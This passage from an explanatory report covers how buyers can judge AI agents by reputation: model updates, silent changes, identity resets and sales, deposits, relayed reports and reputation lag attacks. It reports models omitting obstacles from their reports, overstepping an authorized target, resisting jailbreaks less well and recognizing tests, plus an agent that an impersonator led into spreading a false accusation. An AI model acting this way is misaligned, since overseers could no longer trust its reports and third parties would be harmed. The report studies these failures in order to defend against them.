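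The firm's tests of unreleased versions show how a checklist can miss a change. In May and June, one test version's average score for overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while its checklist average barely changed. Almost all the scores came from a single reviewer, so a change of reviewers can't explain the fall. The problem never reached real candidates. If the firm had retested the agent using only the checklist, it would probably have carried over a good record to a version its reviewer disliked.

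Updates to the underlying language models can have similarly mixed effects. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models, released in November 2026, took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced these omissions. Citing OpenAI's safety report, Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) adds that the new models scored similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were less resistant to jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. In response, OpenAI changed which high-risk requests the models refuse.

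Some updates greatly change one kind of behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when tested without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The older model's record would have been almost useless for predicting how its successor would behave on this test. In the workplace-rule tests by Kang and colleagues, by contrast, the largest gap between two models was 3.3 percentage points, so a record of breaking those rules would have carried over quite well.

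Suppose the old version of a sales agent got 190 of 200 orders right and warned the buyer about 19 of 20 delays. The new version gets its first six orders right but warns about only one of three delays. Results like these are a good reason to decide separately, for each kind of conduct, how much weight the old version's record should have in judging the new one.

| Carry-over weight | Estimate for correct orders | Estimate for warnings about delays |
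|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.49 |

If past updates have rarely affected order accuracy but have often affected reporting, the buyer can give the old evidence a weight of 0.5 for accuracy and 0.05 for reporting. The estimates are then 0.94 for accuracy and 0.49 for reporting, so the buyer can keep ordering but check on delays itself. A single estimate for all conduct would hide this difference, because the agent handles far more orders than delays. Dividing the record leaves less evidence in each category, but a hierarchical model can help here too, by using evidence from similar categories when one has few cases.

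### Changes behind a fixed model name

A carry-over weight is useful only if the buyer knows there has been an update. Zhang and Esposito warn that a vendor can change the model it provides under the same name. The interviewing agent's largest single shift, an improvement of 0.34 standard deviations, came around June 1, seven weeks after the last release. Nothing in the firm's records explained it. The vendor might have altered the model, someone at the firm might have changed a setting outside the recorded code, or the candidates might have been different.

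A buyer can check for silent changes by giving the agent the same tasks at regular intervals. Suppose the buyer keeps 100 tasks with known answers, and the agent got 90 right last month but gets 80 right today. Based on the totals alone, a gap this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Comparing the results task by task can give stronger evidence. Suppose 12 tasks went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. An unchanged agent's answers also vary, but they should switch in both directions about equally often, so a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time.

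Other tests compare the wording or probabilities of a model's answers without checking whether the answers are correct. The hourly checks of 189 hosted models described earlier worked this way. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared samples of text from commercial services with samples from the original published models, and found that 11 of the 31 services produced text measurably different from that of the model they were supposed to be running. If a model's maker has not published it, the buyer has to compare new answers with ones the buyer saved earlier. A detected difference is a reason to lower the carry-over weight and retest, but it does not by itself count against the agent.

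If the buyer can't run such tests, it can estimate how quickly old evaluations lose their value. Zhang and Esposito calculated that the interviewing agent's quality typically moved by 0.086 standard deviations a week between releases. If weekly movements are independent, their typical total grows with the square root of time, so after five weeks it is 0.086 × √5, or about 0.19. Including the uncertainty in the last evaluation raises this to about 0.20, the size of the April improvement. After about five weeks without a new evaluation, the firm could therefore no longer have told whether a change that large had happened.

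The five-week figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range of one to 21 weeks. Most of the movement came in a single jump, and the remaining batches were consistent with no drift. Mittal's example of a thirty-day expiry date falls within that one-to-21-week range, but the right interval for another agent could be much longer or shorter.

Known-answer tests may also become less reliable as models get better at recognizing them. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested than its predecessor did. A new version might pass every test task and still behave differently with real customers. A buyer can make test tasks harder to recognize by copying them from old orders, and can give ordinary dealings more weight than test results when updating its estimate.

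## Agents that abandon, sell or take over an identity

Reputation systems keep records under names, although the conduct comes from whoever controls the name. An agent that abandons a name with a bad record and takes a new one looks like a newcomer. An agent that buys or steals a name with a good record looks trustworthy because of someone else's conduct.

### Leaving a bad name

An agent with a bad reputation can abandon its name and return under a new one, which researchers call an identity reset, or whitewashing. In the plain Beta model, a newcomer starts with an estimate of 0.5, so if new names are free, any agent whose estimate has fallen below 0.5 gains by taking one.

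The obvious defense is to trust newcomers less. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes the losses this causes. In its model, players from a large group meet in random pairs each round and play a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1, and mutual defection earns each 0. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, a fixed share of players leaves and the same number of new players joins. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

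If names were permanent, players could punish anyone who had cheated in the previous round, and nearly everyone would cooperate. When new names are free, a player can cheat and return under a new name with no record. Friedman and Resnick propose a convention called "paying your dues", in which veterans sometimes defect against newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. If 10% of players leave each round, veterans must defect in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. A veteran then expects a payoff of about 1.06 a round and a newcomer about −0.05, a difference of 1.11. Because a cheater has a 90% chance of still being in the game next round, the expected loss from starting again is 1, which cancels the gain from cheating.

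Honest newcomers are treated as badly as returning cheats because nobody can tell them apart. This treatment also lowers the combined payoff, since the newcomer loses 2 each time and the veteran gains only 1. With 10% turnover, the average payoff is about 5% lower than under full cooperation.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better than dues in a large group where players occasionally make mistakes. One alternative is to punish newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated, since otherwise no cheats could be returning under new identities. But if 10,000 players each make a mistake once in 1,000 rounds, about ten will defect by accident every round, so newcomers will always be punished anyway.

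Real markets impose dues on newcomers in various forms. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who might wait for a newcomer's check to clear before shipping, and traders of *Magic* playing cards who expected the person without a reputation to send their cards first.

An entry fee for each new name would replace this mistreatment, but a fee high enough to stop rich players from cheating could keep poor players out. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters 100 times as much to poor players as to rich ones. With 10% turnover, a lifetime of cooperation is worth about 10 to a player, so poor players won't pay more than 10 to join, but deterring a rich cheat takes a fee of about 111.

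### Buying a good name

Steven Tadelis has studied markets in which names are assets that owners can sell. Friedman and Resnick summarize two of his models, which lead to opposite conclusions.

In the first, from 1999, sellers differ in skill, and names can pass from more skilled sellers to less skilled ones. A good name is then weaker evidence of skill, but still some evidence. Suppose sellers that earned their good names deliver properly 95% of the time, while those that secretly bought their names do so 60% of the time. If a fifth of the good names have changed hands, a buyer should expect proper delivery 88% of the time from a seller with a good name. The sellers that earned their names lose too, because buyers will pay them only for 88% reliability.

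The second model, from 2000, shows how secret sales of names can help buyers. A supplier that is about to close has no future business to lose, so it has a reason to save $5 by not shipping its last order. But if a clean name sells for $20 and one with a fresh complaint sells for $10, shipping the order leaves the supplier $5 better off. If buyers could see that a name had a new owner, they would discount its record, nobody would pay much for the name, and the departing supplier would have little reason to protect it.

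Hidden sales are therefore most useful when any supplier could deliver well and the only uncertainty is whether it will make the effort. They do more harm when suppliers differ in skill, or when the new owner intends to cheat. A cheat who expects to steal $5,000 in prepaid orders can outbid an honest successor who expects the name to bring in $3,000 of extra profit.

### Seizing a name

A thief who takes over an account did not have to build its reputation and loses nothing by ruining it, so the best plan is usually to steal as much as possible before anyone notices. Tests based on past outcomes detect this too late. A change in who controls the account is a better warning, if buyers can see it.

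Under ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for registering AI agents, the owner's address can sell an agent's identity or edit its registration, while a separate "agent wallet" signs the agent's everyday messages (Quicknode, *ERC-8004 Identity Registry*, 2026). If the wallet's key leaks, the owner can replace the wallet without giving up the identity.

Changing an agent's wallet requires a cryptographic signature, which CryptoSlate says stops an attacker from swapping the payment address while keeping the reputation. But Quicknode says the signature comes from the new wallet, which a thief would control. So the rule probably stops someone who breaks into the website that hosts the agent's description, but not someone who has stolen the owner's key.

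Transferring the identity clears the wallet automatically. A thief who moves the identity to a new address has to authorize a new wallet, which leaves another entry in the public log. A purchasing agent could pause large orders whenever the owner or the wallet changes.

If the rightful owner regains control, the record from before the takeover becomes useful again. Deliveries that failed during the takeover are weak evidence about the owner's honesty, although they are evidence of poor security.

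### Why a good reputation can tempt an agent to cheat

Gatta and colleagues model an agent that can betray its customers and start again. Its reputation has a score and a record depth, both between 0 and 1. The depth measures how much recent evidence supports the score. Both move part of the way toward the latest evidence each period, as they would with a forgetting factor.

Score and depth determine how much business customers entrust to the agent. In the numerical examples, this volume is the square root of the product of score and depth. An agent with a perfect score but a depth of only 0.04 therefore gets a fifth of the maximum volume.

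Each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or steals a share of the volume. If it steals, it pays a reset cost and starts again with a low score and little history. In this example, the agent can steal 50% of the volume, the honest fee is 5%, a reset costs 0.1, the maximum volume is 1 and a new identity attracts a volume of 0.01. The table compares the total value of staying honest with that of cheating once and then working honestly under a new name. It covers the simplest case, in which reputations change so slowly that an agent's volume stays the same unless it cheats.

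| What $1 next period is worth to the agent now | Volume | Staying honest | Cheating and restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| $0.80 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| $0.95 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| $0.95 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.41 |

A better reputation increases both the fees the agent can earn later and the amount it can steal now. For the patient agent, each extra dollar of volume is worth $1 in present and future fees but only 50 cents if stolen, so a growing reputation makes cheating less attractive. For the impatient agent, the same dollar is worth only 25 cents in fees, so it stays honest while it is small and cheats once its volume passes about 0.39. A buyer who gives the largest orders to the agents with the best records would give the impatient agent large orders just when cheating becomes worthwhile for it.

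In this simple case, a restart does the agent the most harm possible because its new identity never builds a reputation. Losing a reputation would do less harm to an agent that could rebuild it quickly.

### How large a deposit has to be

A marketplace can require a stake, a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. Let κ be the stake as a share of volume, θ the share the agent can steal, f the fee, R the reset cost and *a* the cost of locking up each dollar for one period. For an agent with volume v that looks only at the current period, cheating pays (θ − κ)v − R and honesty pays (f − aκ)v. At the maximum volume, the two are equal when

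$$\kappa = \frac{\theta - f - R/v_{\max}}{1 - a} = \frac{0.5 - 0.05 - 0.1}{1 - 0.02} \approx 0.36$$

With a stake of 36% of volume, either choice earns the largest agent about 0.043. If new identities were free, the stake would have to be 46%. An agent with a volume below about 0.22 needs no stake, because resetting would cost it more than it could gain by cheating.

This threshold leaves out the cost of doing good work. If that cost were 0.03 per period, the stake would have to be about 39%. The threshold also holds only if every cheat forfeits the deposit. If only half did, the largest agent would need a stake of 73%.

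Most importantly, the one-period rule ignores the future. When the future is included, with the same numbers in the slow-moving case, the impatient agent in the table needs a stake of only about 17%, and the patient one needs none. The rule is therefore often too strict, which matters because Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger stake reduces effort among agents that always stay honest. It makes extra business less profitable, so these agents have less reason to earn a better reputation. Effort also falls as an agent's score rises, but increases with the depth of its record.

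Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically, with reputations that rise and fall. Larger stakes and greater patience generally reduced the range of scores and depths at which agents gained by cheating. Making a cheat restart under a new name also generally reduced that range, compared with letting it keep its old name and part of its reputation. But the model dictates which of the two happens, whereas a real agent would choose whichever was better for it.

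When reputations moved quickly, the simple case was a poor guide because temptation could either rise or fall with reputation, depending on the agent's current score and depth. All of these results come from theory and computation, so how real agents respond is not yet known.

### What a reader of the record can see

Current identity schemes differ in how much they reveal about a change of control. ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum's main network on January 29, 2026, according to Antoine (2026), in *The Shape-Shifting Agent*. Ethereum's specification describes three registries:

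- The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token and a link to a file with its name, description and contact addresses.
- The reputation registry stores customers' ratings from 0 to 100, with optional tags.
- The validation registry stores the results of independent checks, such as a third party rerunning the agent's work.

Not every network has all three. 0G Labs (2026) announced a deployment in July with only the identity and reputation registries.

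Ratings are attached to the agent's number, so they stay with it when the token is transferred to a new owner. The specification's summary function returns the number of ratings and their average. A reader can filter the ratings by rater or tag, but not by date or owner, so the average can mix ratings earned under several owners. The registration file has no required field for the agent's language model or instructions.

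| What changes | Does the average rating change? | Can a careful reader find out? |
|---|---|---|
| The token's owner | No | Yes, from the public log of transfers |
| The link to the agent's description | No | Yes, the log keeps every earlier link |
| The description itself, at the same web address | No | Only by comparing it with a saved copy or fingerprint |
| The model or instructions, at the same contact address | No | Not from the registries, unless the owner discloses it |

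An agent's recorded owner may not be the party that controls it. Brickken, a company that registers agents for customers, is the recorded owner by default in one of its modes. Ethereum's ERC-8217 lets an agent's identity belong to another token, so whoever buys that token controls the agent, but the ownership record in ERC-8004 doesn't change. An owner can also hand over a private key or sell the whole company without transferring anything on the blockchain.

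Antoine describes an agent that earns $2,000 per software audit. Its owner switches it to a cheaper model, its score doesn't change, and the client finds out only when an audit misses a serious bug. Antoine writes that ERC-8004 has no standard notice for such changes, but according to Quicknode, the deployed registry logs changes to both the link and the stored data. These log entries appear only after the change has taken effect, and swapping the model behind an unchanged address doesn't create one.

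Developers have proposed several remedies. In *ERC-8172*, Cyberpaisa suggests an optional waiting period before a new link takes effect, so customers have time to react. *ERC-8004 Extension* would let owners disclose an agent's model and back the claim with proof. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would make identities impossible to transfer, so nobody could sell a reputation to a successor that hadn't earned it. Quicknode defends transfers on the grounds that teams hand projects over and companies buy each other. A ban also wouldn't stop anyone from quietly selling the key.

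Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes a draft standard that puts a version number in each agent's name, as in "v1.0.0.payments.example.com". Buyers can then keep a separate record for each version and decide how much of the previous version's record to carry over. In the published example, the checks confirm that the name belongs to a domain, that the registration is current and that the agent holds the right key. They don't examine the model or its instructions, so buyers still depend on the supplier to change the version number when the agent changes, and the supplier can also sell the domain name.

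### Should every agent be tied to a person?

If each agent had a lasting link to a person or company, an agent that cheated could not escape its record by changing names. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) reports on DNSid, a proposal to tie each agent to an existing internet domain. Its supporters argue that firms want their agents to deal with each other across the open web, which has no shared way to prove who is responsible for an agent's actions.

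In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) objects that such links could expose the people who use agents. Browsing records might show that someone visited several airline websites. An agent's instructions could reveal that the same person has a medical condition, a limited budget and a job interview they are hiding from their employer. If services could connect what all of a person's agents do, they could assemble a detailed picture of that person's life.

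One reply is that accountability doesn't require a real name. Ford and Strauss (2008) argue that the problem is usually how easily people can discard an online identity, rather than anonymity itself. They propose "pseudonym parties", in-person gatherings where each attendee can get one online persona.

Friedman and Resnick suggest a cryptographic version, in which an intermediary certifies one permanent pseudonym per person for each community. They compare it to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The intermediary checks who sent the envelope and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto a pseudonym that the intermediary never sees. People can use unrelated pseudonyms in different communities, which answers much of Flanagan's concern, but they can't get a second one in a community where they have cheated. An intermediary that sees a new pseudonym appear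 just after issuing a certificate can still guess whose it is, but users can avoid this by waiting a random length of time before using the pseudonym.

Flanagan also points out that a service can often confirm that an agent has authority to act without knowing who gave it. For a single purchase, proof of authority and a deposit may be enough. But deposits, like entry fees, are easier for rich users to afford.

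The privacy objection is also weaker for some agents than for others. A company that sells parts through an agent has less reason to hide its identity than a patient whose agent is looking for a clinic. A marketplace could require sellers to identify themselves and let buyers use permanent pseudonyms.

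## Reports passed between agents

A purchasing agent that has never dealt with a supplier can ask other buyers about it, but their reports can mislead in ways that its own records don't. The agent's record of its own delivery has the same date as the delivery, while a report that arrives today may describe something that happened last year. If the agent dates the report by its arrival, any rule that discounts evidence by age will treat the event as recent. Agents also repeat what they hear, so one event can reach the purchasing agent by several routes and look like several events.

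### One bad delivery and four buyers

Suppose there are four buyers, and a supplier sends one of them, buyer A, a bad delivery on March 3 because of a faulty machine. The supplier repairs the machine a week later. The buyers have no other evidence about the supplier. Whenever a buyer hears of a failure, it adds a failure to its own record, dated the day it heard.

| Date | What happens | Failures on record |
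|---|---|---|
| March 3 | A receives the bad delivery | A: 1 |
| April 2 | A tells B and C | A: 1, B: 1, C: 1 |
| May 2 | B tells D | A: 1, B: 1, C: 1, D: 1 |
| June 1 | C tells D | A: 1, B: 1, C: 1, D: 2 |
| Later on June 1 | D tells A about two failures | A: 3, B: 1, C: 1, D: 2 |

One bad delivery has become seven recorded failures, and A's own complaint has come back to it as two new ones.

The wrong dates make this worse. With a half-life of 30 days, a failure from March 3 should count as 0.125 on June 1. D's two entries count as 0.5 and 1, for a total of 1.5, which is 12 times the correct weight. The Beta model then gives D an estimate of 0.29 for the supplier instead of 0.47. A's estimate is even lower, at 0.24.

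Both errors disappear if every report includes an identifier for the original event, such as A's order number, and the date it happened. D can then see that B and C are describing the same delivery, and A can recognize its own order. Each buyer ends up with one failure dated March 3 and an estimate of 0.47. Without the date, D would treat the failure as new, and without the identifier, it would count the same old failure twice. A cached Cairn score also needs a date so that an old score isn't mistaken for a new one.

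In *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management*, Yu and Singh avoid double counting by letting agents pass on only what they learned from their own dealings, not opinions that include other agents' reports. B and C would therefore refer D to A, and D would hear the complaint once, from the buyer that received the delivery. This works only if A is still available to answer. A's answer also needs dates, because a summary of its latest dealings could describe last week or two years ago.

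Neither method can establish that the reported event happened. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which someone impersonated an AI agent's owner and falsely told the agent that a person had committed serious misconduct. The agent emailed the accusation to its entire mailing list and to others, and tried to post about it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A report that refers to a particular order is at least easier to check.

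### When agents forget at different rates

An agent can choose a forgetting factor that is sensible for its own use and still mislead others who rely on its reports. Suppose two witnesses have each recorded a long run of successes with a supplier, which then starts to fail every time. One witness uses r = 0.9 and the other r = 0.99, so their effective sample sizes are 10 and 100. After ten failures each, the first witness's estimate is 0.37 and the second's is 0.90. A client that adds their discounted counts together gets 0.85. The first witness's report hardly affects this result because the witness with the longer memory contributes ten times as much evidence.

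In *Modelling Dynamic Forgetting in Distributed Information Systems*, Höning and Schut (2010) modelled a network of agents that passes information about an unreliable service provider to a cautious client. The client uses the information to maximize its profit, then sends feedback into the network. Höning and Schut tested two simple ways of adjusting the discount rates over time, one controlled centrally and one left to the agents, and found that adjustable rates can make the whole system react faster to change.

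If the witnesses in the example passed on dated outcomes instead of discounted totals, the client could choose the rate itself. Applying r = 0.9 to both records would give an estimate of 0.36. But the witnesses would have to store and send much more data and reveal more about their business.

### Reports that contradict what a buyer already believes

Some reputation systems ignore or discount a report if it differs too much from other reports or from the buyer's own experience. In *The Fallacy of Endogenous Discounting of Trust Recommendations*, Muller, Liu and Zhang (2015) call this "endogenous discounting" and prove that it is unsound if the witnesses aren't colluding. They have no objection to discounting reports from unreliable sources.

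Their proof shows that a buyer can evaluate each piece of evidence separately and then combine the results. If θ stands for the supplier's behavior and $e_1, \ldots, e_n$ are the pieces of evidence, then

$$p(\theta \mid e_1, \ldots, e_n) \propto \frac{p(\theta \mid e_1) \times \cdots \times p(\theta \mid e_n)}{p(\theta)^{\,n-1}}$$

The division is necessary because each separate estimate already includes the prior, p(θ), which should count only once. The buyer can evaluate each report by itself and multiply the results without checking whether they agree, so the correct answer never requires discounting a report for being surprising.

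A surprising report has limited influence even on an agent that doesn't discount it for being surprising. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 5% chance that a supplier has turned bad. Each witness tells the truth half the time and otherwise picks "good" or "bad" at random, so a report of "bad" is three times as likely if the supplier really is bad. One such report raises the probability from 5% to 14%, a second to 32% and a third to 59%. A buyer that threw out each report for contradicting its belief would stay at 5%. Discounting reports this way seems especially harmful when agents can change, since the first witnesses to notice a change will always contradict the existing record.

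Muller and colleagues also simulated discounting surprising reports, with witnesses that were accurate half the time. A user that received three reports rating a seller at 0.04, 0.07 and 0.72 rejected the last because it conflicted with the first two. Another user received the same three reports after a good experience with the seller and a middling report, and it rejected the two low ratings and accepted the high one. If the first two reports gave the same wrong answer, which had a 1 in 36 chance, the user tended to reject accurate reports from then on. Users that discounted surprising reports earned consistently less than those that didn't, but still did much better than users that ignored all reports.

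If witnesses coordinate their lies, the part of the proof that assumes independent reports fails, but it remains wrong to reject a report merely because it conflicts with one's own experience. Muller and colleagues still advise against comparing reports with the majority, because a large enough group of liars can become the majority. They recommend looking directly for groups of colluding witnesses.

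A sounder approach is to judge witnesses by how accurate their earlier reports proved to be. Yu and Singh start every witness with a weight of 1 and adjust it after the buyer's own dealing:

$$\text{new weight} = \text{old weight} \times \left(1 - \frac{|\text{report} - \text{outcome}|}{2}\right)$$

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that verifies reports and keeps a Beta estimate of each reporter's reliability. A new reporter starts at 2/3, and at that level a single report from it is enough to trigger an investigation. One false report lowers the estimate to 1/2, and below 2/3 a single report is no longer enough. If each false report counts once, two verified reports then restore the agent's standing.

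An honest witness can seem dishonest if its report is outdated. Suppose a witness truthfully reports 0.95 from its dealings with a supplier's old sales agent, but the buyer rates its first dealing with the new agent only 0.2. Yu and Singh's rule then cuts the witness's weight to about 63% of what it was. To avoid this, the buyer should test a report only against outcomes from the same period, which again requires the dates of the original events.

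### Cheating before the news spreads

Reports of cheating take time to spread, and a dishonest agent can use that time to cheat people who haven't heard them. Sirur and Muller model this formally in *The Reputation Lag Attack*. Pairs of users talk at random times and share everything they know about the attacker. Whenever the attacker has a chance to act, it can deal honestly with a user, cheat one or wait. Every action has a unique index, so users don't count it twice. Each user decides whether to trust the attacker based on how many honest deals and cheats they have heard about. A reputation lag attack succeeds when a user accepts a transaction they would have refused if they had known everything the other users knew.

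Sirur and Muller prove that if reputations don't decay with time, the attacker's best order is to deal honestly first, then wait, then cheat. If a cheat comes just before an honest deal, swapping the two gives reports of the honest deal more time to spread and reports of the cheat less, so no user's opinion of the attacker gets worse. They also prove that more frequent communication among users never helps the attacker on average. Finally, they show that working out whether a given number of cheats is possible is NP-hard, even for an attacker that knows in advance when everyone will talk, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

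That difficulty gives users little protection, because a simple attack plan works almost as well as the best possible one. In *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies*, Sirur and Muller (2022) ran simulations of 400 users, each of whom trusted the attacker until known cheats outnumbered known deals by five. The table shows the most times the attacker could cheat.

| Honest deals beforehand | If news spreads instantly | If news spreads slowly enough |
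|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 64 | 69 | 27,600 |

When reports spread slowly, an attacker can use up each user's trust separately. Fast attackers came close to the maximum of 27,600 by making 64 honest deals, waiting for everyone to hear about those deals, and then cheating. If they mixed the honest deals in with the cheats, each honest deal gained them only about one extra cheat.

The attackers' speed mattered most. Connected users talked once per unit of time on average, and news of one deal took about 0.84 units to reach everyone. Attackers who could act fewer than about 10,000 times per unit gained little from waiting. If users talked once a week, this threshold would be about one attempt a minute, which is easy for a program, but it would be much harder to reach if they talked every second.

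Sirur and Muller recommend spreading news faster, limiting how often an agent can trade and watching for sudden bursts of activity. Some delays arise before users share any reports. In the simulated market in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), ratings become public only after a set number of rounds. A real marketplace could remove this delay by publishing ratings at once. A seller can also create a delay by holding back deliveries so that buyers don't know what to report. Sirur and Muller cite a detector by Sänger and Pernul that looks for this by displaying transactions that buyers haven't yet rated. A marketplace could also cap the number of unrated orders. If the cap were 20 at a time, a seller could cheat on only 20 orders before the first ratings appeared.

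Sirur and Muller also suggest discounting old behavior, so that an attacker's honest deals count for less the longer it waits. They did not test this, and they note that discounting enables other attacks, in which an agent alternates between good and bad conduct, as the flour mill did. The users in their model never lie, but in a real network faster communication would also spread false accusations faster.

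### When private opinions drift apart

Even honest agents that follow the same rules can disagree about who deserves trust. Researchers study this through indirect reciprocity, in which people help those with a good reputation and expect third parties to help them in return. In the standard game, a donor decides whether to give up something small so that a recipient gains something larger. Observers then update their opinion of the donor. Refusing to help a recipient with a good reputation makes the donor look bad, but refusing to help one with a bad reputation can be justified.

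Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified eight social norms, the "leading eight", that sustain cooperation when everyone shares the same opinions. Without shared opinions, a single mistake can spread. Suppose Ana misreads something Carl did, decides that he is bad, and refuses to help him. Bo thinks Carl is good, so he concludes that Ana is bad for refusing. Bo later refuses to help Ana, who considers herself good and so decides that Bo is bad. Ana and Bo now distrust each other, although both have followed the same norm. According to IST Austria's *No cooperation without open communication* (2018), one disagreement can split a population into two opposed groups under some norms.

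*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) simulated players who each saw 90% of other players' interactions and misread 5% of what they saw. In one population of 90 players, a third followed one of the leading eight norms, a third always helped and a third never did. Under four of the norms, followers gave a good reputation to 31%, 31%, 42% and 50% of the players who never helped. Followers of these norms approve when one bad player refuses to help another, so players who never help can improve their reputations by refusing each other.

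Hilbe and colleagues then let 50 players copy the strategies of more successful ones. Each act of help gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up. Players used each of the same four norms less than 1% of the time. Two other norms each survived less than a third of the time, and another lasted longer only because its followers judged everyone to be bad and never helped anyone. Only "consistent standing", under which exactly one action in each situation earns a good reputation, competed successfully with both unconditional strategies, though its followers didn't cooperate fully either.

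Graded scores make a single mistake less damaging. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) had players score each other on a scale such as −5 to 5. An observer raises the donor's score by one for each action it approves of and lowers it by one for each action it disapproves of. A score of 0 or more counts as good. Under four of the leading eight norms, cooperation stayed well above 75% even when players misread 10% of actions. Populations also recovered from a disagreement more often and in fewer steps.

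The buffer that protects a good player's reputation from mistakes also protects it when the player has really changed for the worse. A player with a score of 5 keeps a good reputation until an observer has disapproved of six more actions than it has approved of. With only two grades, the player would lose its good reputation after one disapproved action. A finer scale therefore has the same drawback as a longer memory, though Schmid and colleagues did not study players who build up a good score and then exploit it.

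Randomly forgiving some bad conduct is less promising. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* reports that players who occasionally judge a bad player to be good mostly add to the noise.

Another remedy is to have one authority assess everyone, so that all players use the same reputations. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) identifies which norms are stable under such public assessments, and some remain stable even when the assessments contain errors. Agents could achieve much the same without a central judge by sharing a log of dated events and applying the same norm to it in the same order. A mistake in the log would mislead all of them in the same way, so it wouldn't turn them against each other. However, an agent wrongly marked as bad would be worse off, because no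 other agent would think better of it.

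## Bad records that prevent their own correction

A buyer that wrongly distrusts a supplier stops ordering from it, so the buyer gets no new evidence and may never discover the mistake. If the buyer instead trusts a bad supplier, it soon finds out, because it keeps ordering and the bad deliveries go on the record.

### Why mistaken distrust lasts

Suppose a buyer uses the plain Beta model and permanently drops a supplier once its estimate falls below 0.5, which happens as soon as failures outnumber successes. The buyer will eventually drop every supplier that delivers properly 40% of the time, after five dealings on average. It will also drop a quarter of the suppliers that deliver properly 80% of the time, most of them because their first delivery failed. Those suppliers' estimates then stay below 0.5 because the buyer never deals with them again.

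Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. They show that a learner that repeats whatever has worked becomes biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and unfamiliar ones. The learner can therefore seem to dislike risk or change when it has only followed its own experience.

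Denrell and March find that the bias shrinks if the learner adapts more slowly, less precisely or with a less reliable memory, but the learner then keeps poor options for longer. If the buyer waits until failures outnumber successes by three, it drops fewer than 2% of the suppliers that succeed 80% of the time, instead of 25%. But it keeps those that succeed only 40% of the time for 15 dealings on average, instead of five.

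Some bias remains even if the buyer only reduces its orders. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners who choose an option less often when they think it is inferior. If an underrated supplier gets one order a month instead of one a day, its record takes 30 times as long to recover, while the buyer corrects an overrated supplier's record at the usual rate.

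### Cairn's routing experiment

The same problem affects reputation services that many agents share. In simulations of Cairn, the service with the three-day half-life, Chard and colleagues had each agent repeatedly pick another agent, give it a task and rate the result. Some agents always answered wrongly. The researchers compared three ways of picking agents and measured how well Cairn identified these "liars".

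| How agents picked | F1 score |
|---|---|
| At random, ignoring reputation | 1.00 |
| With probability proportional to the Cairn score | 0.94 |
| Only agents with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2 | 0.07 |

If *P* is the share of flagged agents that are liars and *R* is the share of liars that get flagged, the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If every agent Cairn flagged under the hard filter was a liar, an F1 of 0.07 would mean that it caught fewer than 4% of the liars. The filter cut off requests to low-scoring agents, so the ratings that would have exposed the liars never arrived.

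With the settings in these tests, a single rating of zero lowers a new agent's score to 0.47, which is below the cutoff. Forgetting doesn't help, because as the evidence fades, the score rises toward 0.5 without reaching it and the confidence falls toward zero. A good agent whose first rating is zero is therefore shut out along with the liars. If agents choose in proportion to the score, one at 0.47 still gets half as many requests as one at 0.94, so it can soon show whether it is good or a liar.

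The F1 score measures how well Cairn identified liars but not the harm they did. Random picking scored perfectly because agents kept sending work to liars, who kept getting it wrong. The hard filter, however, protected users from the agents it excluded. Picking agents in proportion to their scores seems a reasonable compromise, since it sends fewer requests to suspect agents than random picking does and identifies liars almost as well.

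Continued contact can also protect good agents from false accusations. Chard and colleagues added agents that rated everyone zero. Cairn flagged almost no good agents while honest raters were in the majority, because their ratings outweighed the false ones. As the two groups approached equal size, Cairn wrongly flagged nearly all the good agents.

### When to test an avoided agent again

A buyer that has dropped a supplier can place a small trial order later. The best time depends on how often suppliers change. Suppose bad suppliers reform at a rate of 0.02 a day and good ones relapse at 0.01 a day.

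Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, give an equation for this kind of change. They built it for facts about the world, such as whether a path is open or what something costs, and not for the behavior of other agents. Let *q* be the probability that a recorded fact no longer holds, λ the rate at which such facts stop being true and μ the rate at which they become true again. If nobody checks for a time Δ, then

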